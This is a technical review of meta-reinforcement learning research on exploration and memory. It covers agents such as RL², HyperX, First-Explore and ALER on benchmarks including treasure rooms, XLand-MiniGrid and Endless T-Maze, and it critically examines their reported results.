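In Ray Maze, the agent navigates by 15 distance measurements, each of which also shows whether the ray has hit a goal. A series has four episodes. Trying a new goal loses 0.4 on average in that episode, but each later episode adds 0.3 on average, because the agent can return to the goal if it was good. Over the rest of the series, trying a new goal therefore yields an average of −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5 if done in the first episode, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third. The best agent tries one goal in the first episode and, if it was bad (a 70% chance), tries another in the second. This earns an average of 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64 per series.

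HyperX averaged 0.07, barely better than the 0 of RL² and VariBAD, and most of that came from one of its five runs. First-Explore averaged 0.47. An agent that always switches to exploiting after the first episode can average at most 0.5, so this is close to perfect if First-Explore explored for only one episode. To reach 0.64, it would have to decide whether to explore again after seeing how the first visit turned out.

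### Did training remove the exploration?

Norman and Clune attribute the failures to the same problem as in the two-goal grid, where training removes exploration before the agent has learned to exploit. The scores without traps support this explanation, as does their bandit experiment. Raising the first lever's reward from 0 to 0.5 lowered RL²'s score from 117.9 points to 56.1, even though this change can only increase the available rewards.

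Too little training is an unlikely cause. In the treasure rooms, the returns of RL² and VariBAD settled near zero almost at once. HyperX improved slowly, but only because it stepped into fewer traps as its bonuses shrank. When Norman and Clune ran it for ten times as many steps, its returns followed the same curve and again ended just below zero.

VariBAD scored 9.6 in the rooms without traps, so it could remember treasures well, but it still stopped exploring once there were traps. Poor memory is harder to rule out for RL², which scored 7.2 without traps, not far above the 5.3 that an agent can reach without remembering earlier episodes. First-Explore scored highest even without traps, so part of its advantage probably comes from other differences, such as its transformer or its training by imitation.

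An experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues removes the need for memory. A simulated robot has to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. It gets a reward for speed only once it is more than five units from its starting point in the right direction, and until then it receives a small penalty for effort. An agent given the exact belief as an input scored −3.0. The same agent scored 824 when it also received a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief. Without the bonus, the agent had perfect information about the task but never tried the right strategy often enough to learn it.

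That robot lost very little by exploring, which suggests that traps are not the only cause of failure. Training fails when the agent rarely finds rewards by exploring, either because penalties discourage it from exploring or because the rewards are too hard to find by chance.

Zintgraf and colleagues also show that a single policy can learn to accept a larger penalty to explore. In their Treasure Mountain task, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle around a mountain. The agent can search the circle or climb the mountain. Climbing carries a larger penalty per step, but reaching the top reveals the treasure's location. HyperX learned to climb in all ten runs, while VariBAD, RL² and the method of Humplik and colleagues learned only to search the circle.

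HyperX's training curve shows how the bonuses helped. Partway through training, the agent climbed to the top and stayed there, because the view was hard to predict and so earned a bonus. Its score dropped, but it was collecting the experience it needed to learn how to use the view. With only the bonus for prediction errors, it learned to climb about 70% of the time, and with only the bonus for unfamiliarity, it never learned to climb.

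A plausible reason HyperX failed in the treasure rooms is that exploring there loses more reward and is useful less often than on the mountain. The view from the mountain always reveals the answer, and getting it reduces the reward only slightly more than walking around does. In the rooms, finding an object reduces the reward by 1 on average and is useful a third of the time, so the agent has to exploit well before the bonuses disappear. However, nobody has varied the two conditions separately.

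A more direct test of Norman and Clune's explanation would be to train RL² in rooms without traps, then add the traps gradually. If they are right, the agent should keep exploring, because it would already know how to use what it finds. The experts in Goal Cycle learned this way, with a penalty that rose in stages.

Rentschler and Roberts argue that an agent trained only to maximize reward will explore without a separate exploration objective if tasks recur and its memory is long enough. But their agent trained only on random moves, so it couldn't learn to avoid exploring in this way. They also filled its memory with random episodes from the environment before each test, which did some of the exploring for it. Counting rewards from later episodes during training still helped in their grid with holes, where the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 when those rewards were ignored.

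The two positions are compatible. The strategies that earn the most total reward in the treasure rooms do explore, but an agent that learns from its own behaviour may stop producing the data it needs to discover this.

### What First-Explore costs

First-Explore took more computing time than the other methods in two of the three environments. Each run took about 50 hours on one graphics processor in the treasure rooms and 75 in Ray Maze, compared with 10 for each of the other methods. Norman and Clune ended those shorter runs early because the methods had stopped improving, so the difference in time isn't evidence that they would have caught up in longer runs. On the bandit, RL² ran for 40 hours and First-Explore for 20.

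A more serious problem is that the exploring policy ignores penalties. This lets it learn in the treasure rooms, and the choice of k limits the total damage by setting how many episodes the agent explores. Within those episodes, though, nothing discourages the agent from walking into a trap it already knows. Norman and Clune warn that a robot cook exploring this way could endanger people, and they suggest adding a separate safety penalty.

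The exploring policy also plans only one episode ahead, because it gets credit only for the exploiting episode that comes next. Norman and Clune illustrate the problem with someone who has four days to explore a plain and starts from the centre every morning. Spiralling outwards covers as much new ground on the first day as any other route, but the explorer then has to recross that ground on each of the following days. Exploring a different quarter of the plain each day is just as good on the first day and better overall.

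### Other remedies

A simpler remedy is to keep one policy and use the variant of the training objective that excludes the first few episodes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) includes this variant as an option for language models that search for information. The exploratory episodes stay in the model's context, and in the paper's experiments this helped on a task that requires several rounds of search.

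But ignoring early rewards makes credit assignment harder. Norman and Clune object to E-RL², an earlier method that does this, because it is hard to tell during training which of several exploring episodes made a later success possible. First-Explore avoids this problem by testing the exploiting policy after every exploring episode. E-RL² also fixes the number of exploring episodes before training, whereas First-Explore sets it after training.

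MetaBFM lets the user decide even later. Its policy takes a setting α, where 1 means to explore and 0 means to exploit the current estimate of the rewards. In a five-by-five grid where every cell has its own hidden reward, agents that began with a high α and lowered it did better over six episodes than agents that exploited from the start, provided rewards were sparse. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* doesn't test the method in rooms with traps. In such rooms, a high α should make the agent explore despite the penalties, with the same risks as First-Explore.

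*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) uses a discount factor between episodes to adjust how much later episodes count during training. A higher value encourages exploration, but the best value differed between environments. The treasure rooms illustrate why, because the discount factor needed to make exploration worthwhile depends on ρ. With a discount factor of g and ρ = −4, a blind visit in the first episode is worth −1 + (g + g² + … + g⁹)/3, which is positive only if g is above about 0.77. With ρ = 0, a blind visit is worthwhile at any discount factor.

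Better memory can help when exploring has little downside but agents repeat themselves. *METTA* (2026) compares the paths of agents using three methods in a maze where rewards are rare. With two of the methods, agents repeated much the same paths across episodes 1, 2, 5 and 10, even at the end of training. With METTA, which has a separate memory for past episodes, the agent searched widely at first and then headed more directly for the goal. The comparison is based on example paths.

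Ordinary training over several episodes may also be enough in such mazes. According to *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a language model trained this way, without being told to reflect on its mistakes, entered more new states after failed attempts than one trained on single episodes.

Neither these mazes nor the version of Treasure Rooms in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) tests whether an agent will accept a loss to learn something. In that version, language models collect up to three balls per episode, each worth between 1 and 10, so a bad choice uses up one of the three picks but never brings the total below zero.

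## XLand-MiniGrid: hidden goals and hidden rules across millions of tasks

In Dark Treasure Rooms, every task rewards the agent for stepping on a good cell, and the agent only has to find out which cells are good. XLand-MiniGrid also hides what the agent is supposed to do. The goal may be to hold a particular object, to stand beside one or to put two objects next to each other. Some of these objects don't exist at the start, so the agent has to make them by combining others, without ever being given the rules for doing so. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) released the software with four benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents) of at least a million tasks each.

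XLand-MiniGrid's tasks are modelled on those of AdA ("adaptive agent"). In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer and colleagues trained AdA in XLand 2.0, a large collection of computer-generated 3D worlds with their own goals and transformation rules. AdA keeps its memory between episodes, as RL² does. Bauer and colleagues attribute its fast adaptation to a vast and varied set of training tasks, a large attention-based memory, and a curriculum that favours tasks at the edge of the agent's abilities.

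However, AdA has information that XLand-MiniGrid withholds. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) points out that AdA's policy receives information about the goal and how the environment works. AdA's results are therefore not evidence that an agent can work out the goal from rewards alone.

Few researchers could build on AdA directly, because XLand is not public and a training run takes five weeks. XLand-MiniGrid keeps the goals and rules but replaces the 3D worlds with a flat grid, which runs at millions of steps per second on graphics processors.

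### What the agent sees

The observation window is usually five by five cells. The network receives each cell as two codes, one for what is there (a wall, a door, a ball, a key) and one for its colour. The agent can step forward, turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down and open a door. It can carry only one object at a time.

At every reset, the program moves the objects to new random places but keeps the same goal and rules throughout the series. Old positions are therefore useless, as in the red and blue grid, but a combination of objects that worked before will work again.

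If the agent meets the goal at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the step limit, and the episode ends. Everything else gives 0. Unlike in the treasure rooms, exploring never earns the agent less than standing still, because there are no penalties, though a wrong move can still waste the episode.

### One task worked through

Each task is a tree with the goal at its root. Each node below the root is a rule that produces an object needed one level up. The program places on the grid only the objects at the ends of the branches.

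In an example from Nikulin and colleagues, the goal is to put a red circle beside a green circle. The grid starts with a green circle but no red one. The only rule in the tree turns a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they are on neighbouring cells. So the agent has to carry the pyramid to the square, pick up the red circle that appears and put it down beside the green one.

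The task also has a dead end. If the agent puts the only purple square beside a yellow circle, another rule uses up the square, and the agent can no longer make the red circle in that episode. It can see that the objects have changed, but not that the change was harmful, because the reward is 0, the same as for a useful step that doesn't yet meet the goal.

Suppose these four objects are the only ones on a nine-by-nine grid with a limit of 243 steps. A series could begin like this:

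| Episode | What the agent does | Reward | What is worth remembering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts the purple square beside the yellow circle, then tries the remaining objects until time runs out | 0 | This combination probably ruins the attempt |
| 2 | Makes a red circle, tries it beside the yellow circle, then puts it beside the green one at step 150 | 0.44 | How to make the red circle, and where it belongs |
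| 3 | Repeats the two useful combinations, finishing at step 60 | 0.78 | The same |

Four objects form six pairs, of which only two have any effect at the start. An agent that tries the pairs in random order will try the ruinous pair before the other effective one half of the time. It will keep ruining half of its attempts if it has no memory of earlier episodes, whereas an agent with memory may need only one failure to learn to avoid that pair.

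Once the agent knows the whole recipe, it needs to remember the dead end only to avoid putting the square down in the wrong place. In tasks with more steps, the agent learns the recipe in pieces over several episodes, so it has to remember the dead ends for longer.

### Distractors and the step limit

The benchmarks differ mainly in the depth of the tree, which is the number of levels of rules below the goal. Each object that a goal or rule needs can come from at most one further rule, and no rule needs more than two objects. This gives the following limits:

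| Benchmark | Depth | Useful rules (at most) | Distractor rules (at most) | Distractor objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Small | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Distractor objects do nothing. Distractor rules turn objects that the agent needs into useless ones, as with the yellow circle in the example, to stop the agent from simply trying everything. A full tree in the high benchmark starts with 16 useful objects and one distractor. These already form 136 pairs, and the agent may trigger up to four dead ends among them.

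The step limit is also meant to keep an agent without memory from solving every episode by brute force. As a rule of thumb, Nikulin and colleagues set the default to three times the number of cells in the grid, or 507 steps on a 13×13 grid.

The limit probably doesn't achieve this for the easiest tasks. Suppose the goal in a trivial task is to hold a certain object, and the grid contains that object and three distractors. If each attempt takes 20 steps, an agent that picks up the objects in random order needs 50 steps on average, which earns a reward of about 0.81 on a nine-by-nine grid. An agent that remembers the right object from an earlier episode earns 0.93, so memory adds only 0.12. A high average score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of memory between episodes. In a task with dead ends, memory can reduce the failure rate from half to almost zero.

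### The RL² baseline

Nikulin and colleagues trained RL² agents on each benchmark with the goal and rules hidden. The grid had 13×13 cells and four rooms, and the agent's memory state was a list of 1,024 numbers. During training, the agent had 12,800 steps on each task, enough for at least 25 episodes, or more if it solved the task faster. Training for ten billion steps took three to five hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then tested the agents on 4,096 tasks with 25 episodes each and averaged the results over five training runs.

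XLand-MiniGrid mainly reports the 20th percentile of return across tasks, which is the return that the agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of them. It prefers this to the average because easy tasks can raise the average even if the agent fails on many harder ones. But any agent that earns nothing on more than a fifth of the tasks scores 0, whether it fails on 25% of them or all of them.

RL² was far from optimal on the benchmarks, especially by this measure. Nikulin and colleagues also trained the agent on the high benchmark for one trillion steps, a hundred times as many as before, using eight graphics processors for three days, but its performance hardly improved.

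The agent could fail because it explores poorly, remembers poorly, or can't carry out the long sequence of moves even if it knows what to do. One experiment suggests that hiding the goal is only part of the difficulty. Nikulin and colleagues gave an agent the goal and all the rules as inputs, trained it on 65,536 tasks from the medium benchmark and tested it on 1,024 new ones. It solved simple tasks, though not in the fastest way, and its 20th-percentile score was close to 0. Its training setup differed from RL²'s, so comparing their results doesn't measure how much of RL²'s difficulty comes from the hidden information.

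The agent in that experiment would probably have improved with more training on easier grids. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent for 25 billion steps on single-room grids, again showing it the goal and rules. It handled new tasks quite well. Without this preparation, agents that trained on just one of the hardest tasks sometimes never received any reward, even though they could practise it repeatedly. Forgetting can't explain these failures, because the agents had never found a solution.

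### Unseen goal types

A test task can be new because it combines familiar kinds of goals and rules with different objects, or because it has a kind of goal that never occurred in training. Nikulin and colleagues tested the second case by training RL² on only three types of goals: holding an object, standing next to an object, and putting two objects next to each other. This left about 300,000 training tasks in each benchmark. They tested the agent on 4,096 tasks with other types of goals, such as placing one object directly above another or moving an object to a specific cell.

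The agent did much worse on the new types in every benchmark, including the trivial one, where it doesn't have to combine any objects. The new goals are related to the old ones but more specific. An agent that has learned to put two objects side by side will sometimes put the second one on the correct side by accident. When it doesn't, it gets no reward and may treat the pair as wrong, because that was always the reason a pair failed in training. To succeed, it would have to try the same pair again in a different arrangement.

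A speculative explanation is that RL² learns to narrow down only the possibilities that occurred in training. If the correct goal isn't among them, remembering every failed attempt perfectly may not help.

### Learning from recorded histories

Some later methods learn from recordings of other agents instead of their own attempts. XLand-100B is the largest collection of these recordings. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of almost 29,000 tasks from the medium benchmark and recorded how it improved. The dataset contains 2.5 billion episodes and took 50,000 GPU hours to produce. A smaller dataset covers 10,000 trivial tasks on nine-by-nine grids.

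The agents that produced the main dataset first trained on many tasks with the goal and rules visible. The researchers hid this information before recording, so it isn't in the dataset. A network that learns from the recordings has to infer the task from observations, actions and rewards.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues used the recordings to train a transformer by Algorithm Distillation. This method teaches the network to predict the next action in a history that spans several episodes. Because the recorded agent gets better over time, the network can learn to improve at a new task in the same way, without changes to its weights.

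They tested the network on 1,024 new tasks with the goal hidden. With the trivial dataset, its average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. The increase shows that the network used its earlier experience, but the network was still far from solving the tasks. The recorded agents, which had each practised on only one task, reached an average of 0.915. With the main dataset, the network improved faster but reached a similar level.

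The network also did poorly on tasks from its own training data when they involved many rules, so generalization isn't the only problem. Its limited memory may have contributed. In the trivial tasks, a context of 1,024 steps holds only four failed episodes of 243 steps, but more than 40 successful ones of average length. The agent therefore quickly loses its record of failures while it still needs that record to rule out possibilities.

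A second method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), didn't learn to adapt even on trivial tasks. It predicts the best action from an unordered set of past steps on the same task. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues examined the problem in Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. DPT learned to find both if it received a signal showing whether it had the key, but found only the key without that signal. The agent needs to know which of the two to visit next, as well as where they are. XLand-MiniGrid also requires the agent to know what it has already done, because the next useful step depends on which objects it has combined.

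### Learning values instead of copying actions

Algorithm Distillation copies whatever the recorded agents did, including their mistakes. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the transformer but trains it to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The goal stays hidden, but the network receives the agent's past rewards.

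They used only 1% of the trivial dataset: one history per task, with the last two thirds removed. After 150 episodes on new tasks, Algorithm Distillation had an average return of 0.21. The best of the three value-based methods had 0.45, slightly more than the 0.4 that Algorithm Distillation had reached with a hundred times as much data and 500 episodes.

Removing the end of each history especially disadvantages a method that copies actions, because most of the good play is there. A value-based method can still learn which of the recorded actions led to reward. The result therefore shows the advantage of learning values from poor data, and the gap might be smaller with complete histories.

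It is less clear how much the agent adapts. Over all 150 episodes, it earned 46% as much as an expert. If the expert's average return was about 0.9, as it was for the recorded agents, the agent averaged about 0.42 per episode, close to the 0.45 it earned in its last episode. In that case, it must have reached most of its final level early, either because it learned quickly from the first episodes or because it was already good at searching within a single episode.

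### Practising on self-made goals

Pappalardo's method, ULEE, trains an agent without rewards from the environment. One network searches for situations that are hard for the agent to reproduce, and another estimates how often the agent would succeed after several episodes of practice. ULEE then trains the agent on goals with an estimated success rate between 10% and 90%. In the main version, a goal specifies how many objects of each kind should be on the grid, and the agent can change these counts by picking up or combining objects.

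At test time, the agent faces XLand-MiniGrid's ordinary goals and has to discover them from rewards. In 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many goals as an agent that moved at random. Its average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes. But in two of the three task sets, it earned no reward on 60% of tasks, so its score there would be 0 by Nikulin and colleagues' measure. The trained agent was also a better starting point than random weights for up to five billion further steps of RL²-style training, again with hidden goals.

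Two features of the experiment make it hard to interpret the threefold increase as evidence that the agent remembers goals. Pappalardo kept the starting positions of all objects the same throughout a series, whereas the standard version shuffles them, so an agent that succeeds once can repeat its path without knowing which part of it met the goal. The agent's memory also reaches back at most 256 steps, the length of one failed episode. It can remember and repeat a short successful episode, but it forgets the start of a failed one before the next is over. Retrying until something works and then repeating it could account for much of the improvement.

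Pappalardo also tested the agent on MiniGrid-Memory, the maze with a cue and two candidate goals. The agent scored 0.47 in the smaller version and 0.51 in the larger one. An agent that walks quickly to a randomly chosen goal would get just under 0.5, so these scores don't show that the agent remembered the cue.

These results can't be ranked against those of Tarasov and colleagues, who used smaller grids, more episodes and a different measure. Hoppmann and Scholz describe this as a general problem in meta-reinforcement learning, where researchers use different benchmarks and often don't define their performance measures clearly.

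### Extra rewards and extra information

Other methods make the tasks easier by giving the agent or its training algorithm more information. ARM-FM, by Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to divide a task into subgoals, such as picking up a blue key. The agent receives a description of its current subgoal and an extra reward for completing it, so the goal is not hidden and the agent doesn't need to remember which subgoals it has completed.

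Creus Castanver and colleagues trained one agent on up to ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks at once. With their full method, which adds extra rewards and a description of what to do next, the agent kept a high success rate, while an agent with only the ordinary rewards failed as the number of tasks grew. An agent given only the extra rewards could learn several tasks but struggled, and one given only the description did worse. The extra rewards therefore solved much of the training problem, but the description also helped.

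In the version without descriptions, the policy isn't given the goal. But with only ten tasks, it might identify a task from the objects in view and produce the right behaviour from its weights, without having to discover anything during the test.

*State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) introduced STRAT, which trains the network to predict a short description of its situation, including its position, the goal, the current subgoal and what it is carrying. The simulator gives the correct description to the training algorithm but never to the policy as an input.

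Nasir and colleagues trained a new agent for each of 60 tasks on a nine-by-nine grid. Agents solved the tasks whose goal object was already on the grid, both with and without STRAT. Agents with STRAT did better on every task that required making an object and then reaching or holding it. They also did better on 40% of the tasks that required putting a newly made object beside another one, but neither method solved the rest. Both methods failed on the hardest tasks, which required lining up two objects at an earlier step.

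Although the policy never sees the goal, these results don't show that it can discover one. Each agent practises a single task for ten million steps, so its weights can store the goal, and it has nothing new to find out at test time. Knowing the goal also doesn't seem to be the main reason STRAT helps. On one task that required making an object, an agent that predicted only the goal and subgoal had an average return of around 0.1, while one that predicted only its position and the effect of its last action did well. The agent lacked a good record of where it was and whether it was making progress, which it needs even when the goal never changes.

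## When the good colour changes during the task

In the tasks described so far, a correct answer stays correct until the task ends. Suppose instead that the program in the two-goal grid swaps the values of the two goals with probability 0.1 before every visit after the first. An agent that sticks to what it learned on its first visit picks the good goal 90% of the time on the next visit, 66% on the fifth repeat visit and 55% on the tenth. In general, if the program has had k chances to swap the values, each with probability s, the first answer is still right with probability

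½(1 + (1 − 2s)ᵏ).

The accuracy of the old answer approaches ½, the same as for an agent without memory. With a penalty of 3, a visit is worthwhile only if the agent is right more than 75% of the time, so from the fourth repeat visit on, acting on the old answer loses reward on average.

An agent that updates its answer after every visit is right 90% of the time throughout. The one-bit policy for the original grid already does this, because it flips the stored colour after every penalty. An agent that computes a belief b that red is good needs an extra step if the values can change. In the original grid, b reaches 0 or 1 after one visit, and no later evidence can move it, because 0 multiplied by anything is still 0. The agent therefore has to replace b by (1 − s)b + s(1 − b) before each visit, which pulls the belief back towards ½.

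### Forgetting, encoding and combining

Shchendrigin and colleagues write a change to the memory state as

mₜ₊₁ = W(F(mₜ), E(ηₜ)),

where ηₜ = (aₜ, oₜ₊₁) is the latest action together with the observation that followed it. F keeps or discards parts of the old memory, E encodes the new input and W combines the two. Suppose the memory contains "red is good" and the agent steps on red and receives a penalty. E encodes the penalty, F drops the old entry, and W stores "blue is good".

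If F doesn't drop the old entry, the memory contains both colours, and the agent can choose correctly only if it also has information about which entry is newer. Esslinger and colleagues' transformer did at least as well on its beacon task without information about the order of its observations as with it, but an agent needs that information when a later cue cancels an earlier one.

A follow-up paper, *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), sorts observations by how they affect the correct answer. An observation that leaves the answer unchanged requires retention, and one that sets a new answer regardless of the old one requires rewriting. If the new answer depends on the old one, as with an instruction to do the opposite, the agent needs what the paper calls experience fusion. An agent that has discarded the old answer can still manage rewriting, but not fusion.

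### From the T-maze to Endless T-Maze

The T-maze came to artificial intelligence from neuroscience. In Bakker's version, from *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the goal is north or south of the junction at the far end. The agent gets a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one, and either turn ends the episode. Guessing gives an average reward of 1.95, so the agent has no reason to avoid the junction.

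Bakker's LSTM agent learned the task in all ten training runs for corridors of up to 50 steps, and in fewer runs when the corridor was longer. A lookup table with one memory bit, which the agent could switch on and off, did worst of the three systems he compared. One bit is enough to solve the task, but this system had trouble learning to use it. The sign stays valid until the end of the episode, so the classic T-maze tests only whether the agent can remember it.

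Endless T-Maze, by Shchendrigin and colleagues, chains n such corridors together. At the start of each corridor, the agent sees a new cue for one step, and this cue replaces the previous one. The agent observes three numbers, two for the cue and one for its position along the corridor. Both cue numbers are 0 after the first step in each corridor. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct turn, -1 for a wrong turn and -0.01 for every other step. The corridors either are all the same length or have random lengths up to a maximum.

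Shchendrigin and colleagues tested an LSTM agent, a memory-free baseline and three newer designs. GTrXL is a transformer with added gates and a record of the last 100 steps. FFM (fast and forgetful memory) stores traces that fade exponentially. SHM (stable Hadamard memory) stores a matrix and learns which parts of it to strengthen or weaken.

The junction looks the same whichever cue came before it, so an agent without memory turns correctly half of the time. If the cues are independent, it gets all n turns right with probability (½)ⁿ. The last column gives this value:

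| Corridor length | n | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
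| 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Random, up to 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Random, up to 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Random, up to 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
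| Random, up to 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Random, up to 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Random, up to 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In corridors of fixed length, the memory-free agent scored close to the guessing rate, though slightly above it for three corridors. The way the researchers selected agents probably explains the excess. According to Shchendrigin and colleagues' follow-up, they saved each agent at regular intervals during training and reported the version that did best on the same 100 test episodes. If 20 saved versions all guessed independently, the best would average about 0.19 for three corridors, above the guessing rate of 0.125.

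### Scores below the guessing rate

In corridors of random length, the memory-free agent did much worse than guessing. It must often have failed to turn at the junction, since it can't have remembered the cue and done the opposite. A guess there earns 0 on average, which is better than waiting only because waiting loses 0.01 per step. Bakker's rewards give an agent without memory a much stronger incentive to turn.

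The follow-up includes a maze with a single junction and up to 16 branches. With more branches, guessing becomes worse than waiting, as in the two-goal grid. With eight branches, a guess is worth −0.75 on average, while an agent that never chooses loses only 0.20 before time runs out. No agent succeeded more than 35% of the time with eight or more branches, and many scored 0.

A low score in Endless T-Maze doesn't show that an agent kept following an outdated cue. An agent that always followed the first cue would get the first turn right and each later turn right half the time, so its success rate for n corridors would be (½)ⁿ⁻¹, or 0.25 for three. With random lengths of up to 10, FFM solved one corridor every time but scored 0.00 with three. It did worse than an agent that never updated its memory would, so the new cues or the longer episodes must have caused some other problem as well.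 An experimenter could identify agents that fail to update by checking whether their wrong turns follow the previous cue.

GTrXL's results also provide little evidence about rewriting, because it did no better than guessing even with a single corridor. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that its training is unstable when rewards are rare. Transformers can retain a cue for this long, since Ni and colleagues' transformer did so for 1,500 steps in a T-maze that penalized every delay. But GTrXL scored 0.61 with ten corridors of length 5, far above the guessing rate of 0.001, so at least some of its training runs learned to follow new cues.

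### Does a memory need a forget gate?

Only the LSTM among these agents handled random lengths. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute this to its forget gate, which learns when to clear stored information. They also compared the LSTM with a plain recurrent network, which has no gates, and with a GRU, a simpler design with two gates. The plain network handled only some changes in the number of corridors between training and testing. The GRU did better, and the LSTM adapted best to new corridor lengths.

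FFM's fading traces may explain why its results differ between fixed and random corridor lengths. If every corridor has ten steps, the current cue is always the same age when the agent reaches the junction, so the policy can learn how strong the cue's trace will be. With random lengths, the strength varies.

However, although each agent trained for two million steps, the number of weight updates differed widely. According to the published settings, the LSTM received about 39,000 updates, compared with about 2,900 for GTrXL and 1,500 for FFM and SHM. The comparison therefore tests whole training set-ups, not just types of memory. The number of runs is also uncertain. Shchendrigin and colleagues report ten runs per score, but the LSTM's score of 0.69 has a standard error of 0.31, which is possible only with three runs or fewer. For example, two perfect runs and one with a success rate of 0.07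 would produce these figures.

Later results from the same group show that a forget gate isn't necessary. S5, a recurrent network that lacks an LSTM-style forget gate, scored 1.00 in all eight settings with random lengths. So did ALER, the group's own design, which adds ten memory slots to an LSTM. When ALER writes new content x, it changes slot i from mᵢ to

(1 − wᵢ)mᵢ + wᵢx,

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 over all the slots. The factor 1 − wᵢ does the forgetting, x is the encoded input and the sum combines them. A weight close to 1 replaces the slot's old content in a single step, and the other slots hardly change. After training on ten corridors of length 10, ALER still scored 1.00 in corridors of length 30, while the LSTM fell below 0.5 at length 20 and to 0 at length 30.

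An agent can also learn to follow the new cue without erasing the old one from memory. Shchendrigin and colleagues tested trained ALER agents on 20 corridors of length 50, and the agents completed them in 72% of episodes. At the junctions, a simple classifier could read the current cue from the LSTM's memory state with 100% accuracy and the previous cue with 98%.

### When the new answer depends on the old one

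The follow-up tests fusion by adding symbols called runes to a T-maze with a single junction. The agent sees the cue at the start and may then cross a rune that reverses it. ALER and S5 succeeded at least 99% of the time on all five combinations of runes. The LSTM scored 0.84 when the reversing rune was the only one, and 0.78 when a second rune with no effect could also appear.

These LSTM scores are less impressive than they look, because the reversing rune appears in 80% of episodes. An agent that always reverses the cue, without checking for the rune, therefore succeeds 80% of the time. The 0.78 score has a standard error of 0.00, so all five training runs had practically the same success rate on the same test episodes, as we would expect if they had all learned this shortcut.

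Another combination supports this explanation. It adds a rune that cancels the next one, so the cue is reversed in only 48% of episodes and the shortcut is no better than guessing. The LSTM scored 1.00 on this supposedly harder task, so it could learn how runes change the cue. It seems to have relied on the shortcut when that already earned most of the reward.

### Color-Cubes

In Color-Cubes, also by Shchendrigin and colleagues, the agent has to fetch coloured cubes from a grid. An episode has several rounds. At the start of each round, the program gives the agent a target colour and shows it the colours and positions of all the cubes. It then hides this information, so the agent has to remember where to go as it walks to the target. Picking up the right cube earns +1, ends the round and moves that cube to a new place. Steps away from the target carry a small penalty.

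During a round, one of the other cubes may jump to a new cell at any step. In the medium version, the agent then sees the colours and positions of all the cubes again. In the extreme version, it sees only the positions and has to work out which cube moved. Both versions use three cubes, three rounds, a five-by-five grid and a jump probability of 0.3 per step. The trivial version has one cube and one round.

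In the trivial version, GTrXL, SHM and FFM succeeded every time, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time, and the memory-free agent never succeeded. Every agent scored 0.00 in the medium and extreme versions.

In the trivial version, which requires no rewriting, the LSTM was the worst of the four agents with memory, despite being the best agent in Endless T-Maze. GTrXL, which couldn't reliably remember a left or right cue, solved the trivial version every time. So an agent's score on one memory task is a poor guide to its score on another, even when both require it to retain a single fact.

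Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the zeros may reflect memories that fail when forgetting alone is not enough. They say an agent has to record every jump to succeed in the later rounds. But under their rules, the target cube stays in place until the agent picks it up, and the agent sees everything again at the start of the next round. An agent could therefore ignore all the jumps, remember the target's position for the few steps it takes to get there, and then replace it with the next target's position. This makes each medium round similar to the trivial version, except that the agent has to pick out the named cube from three and ignore updates about the others.

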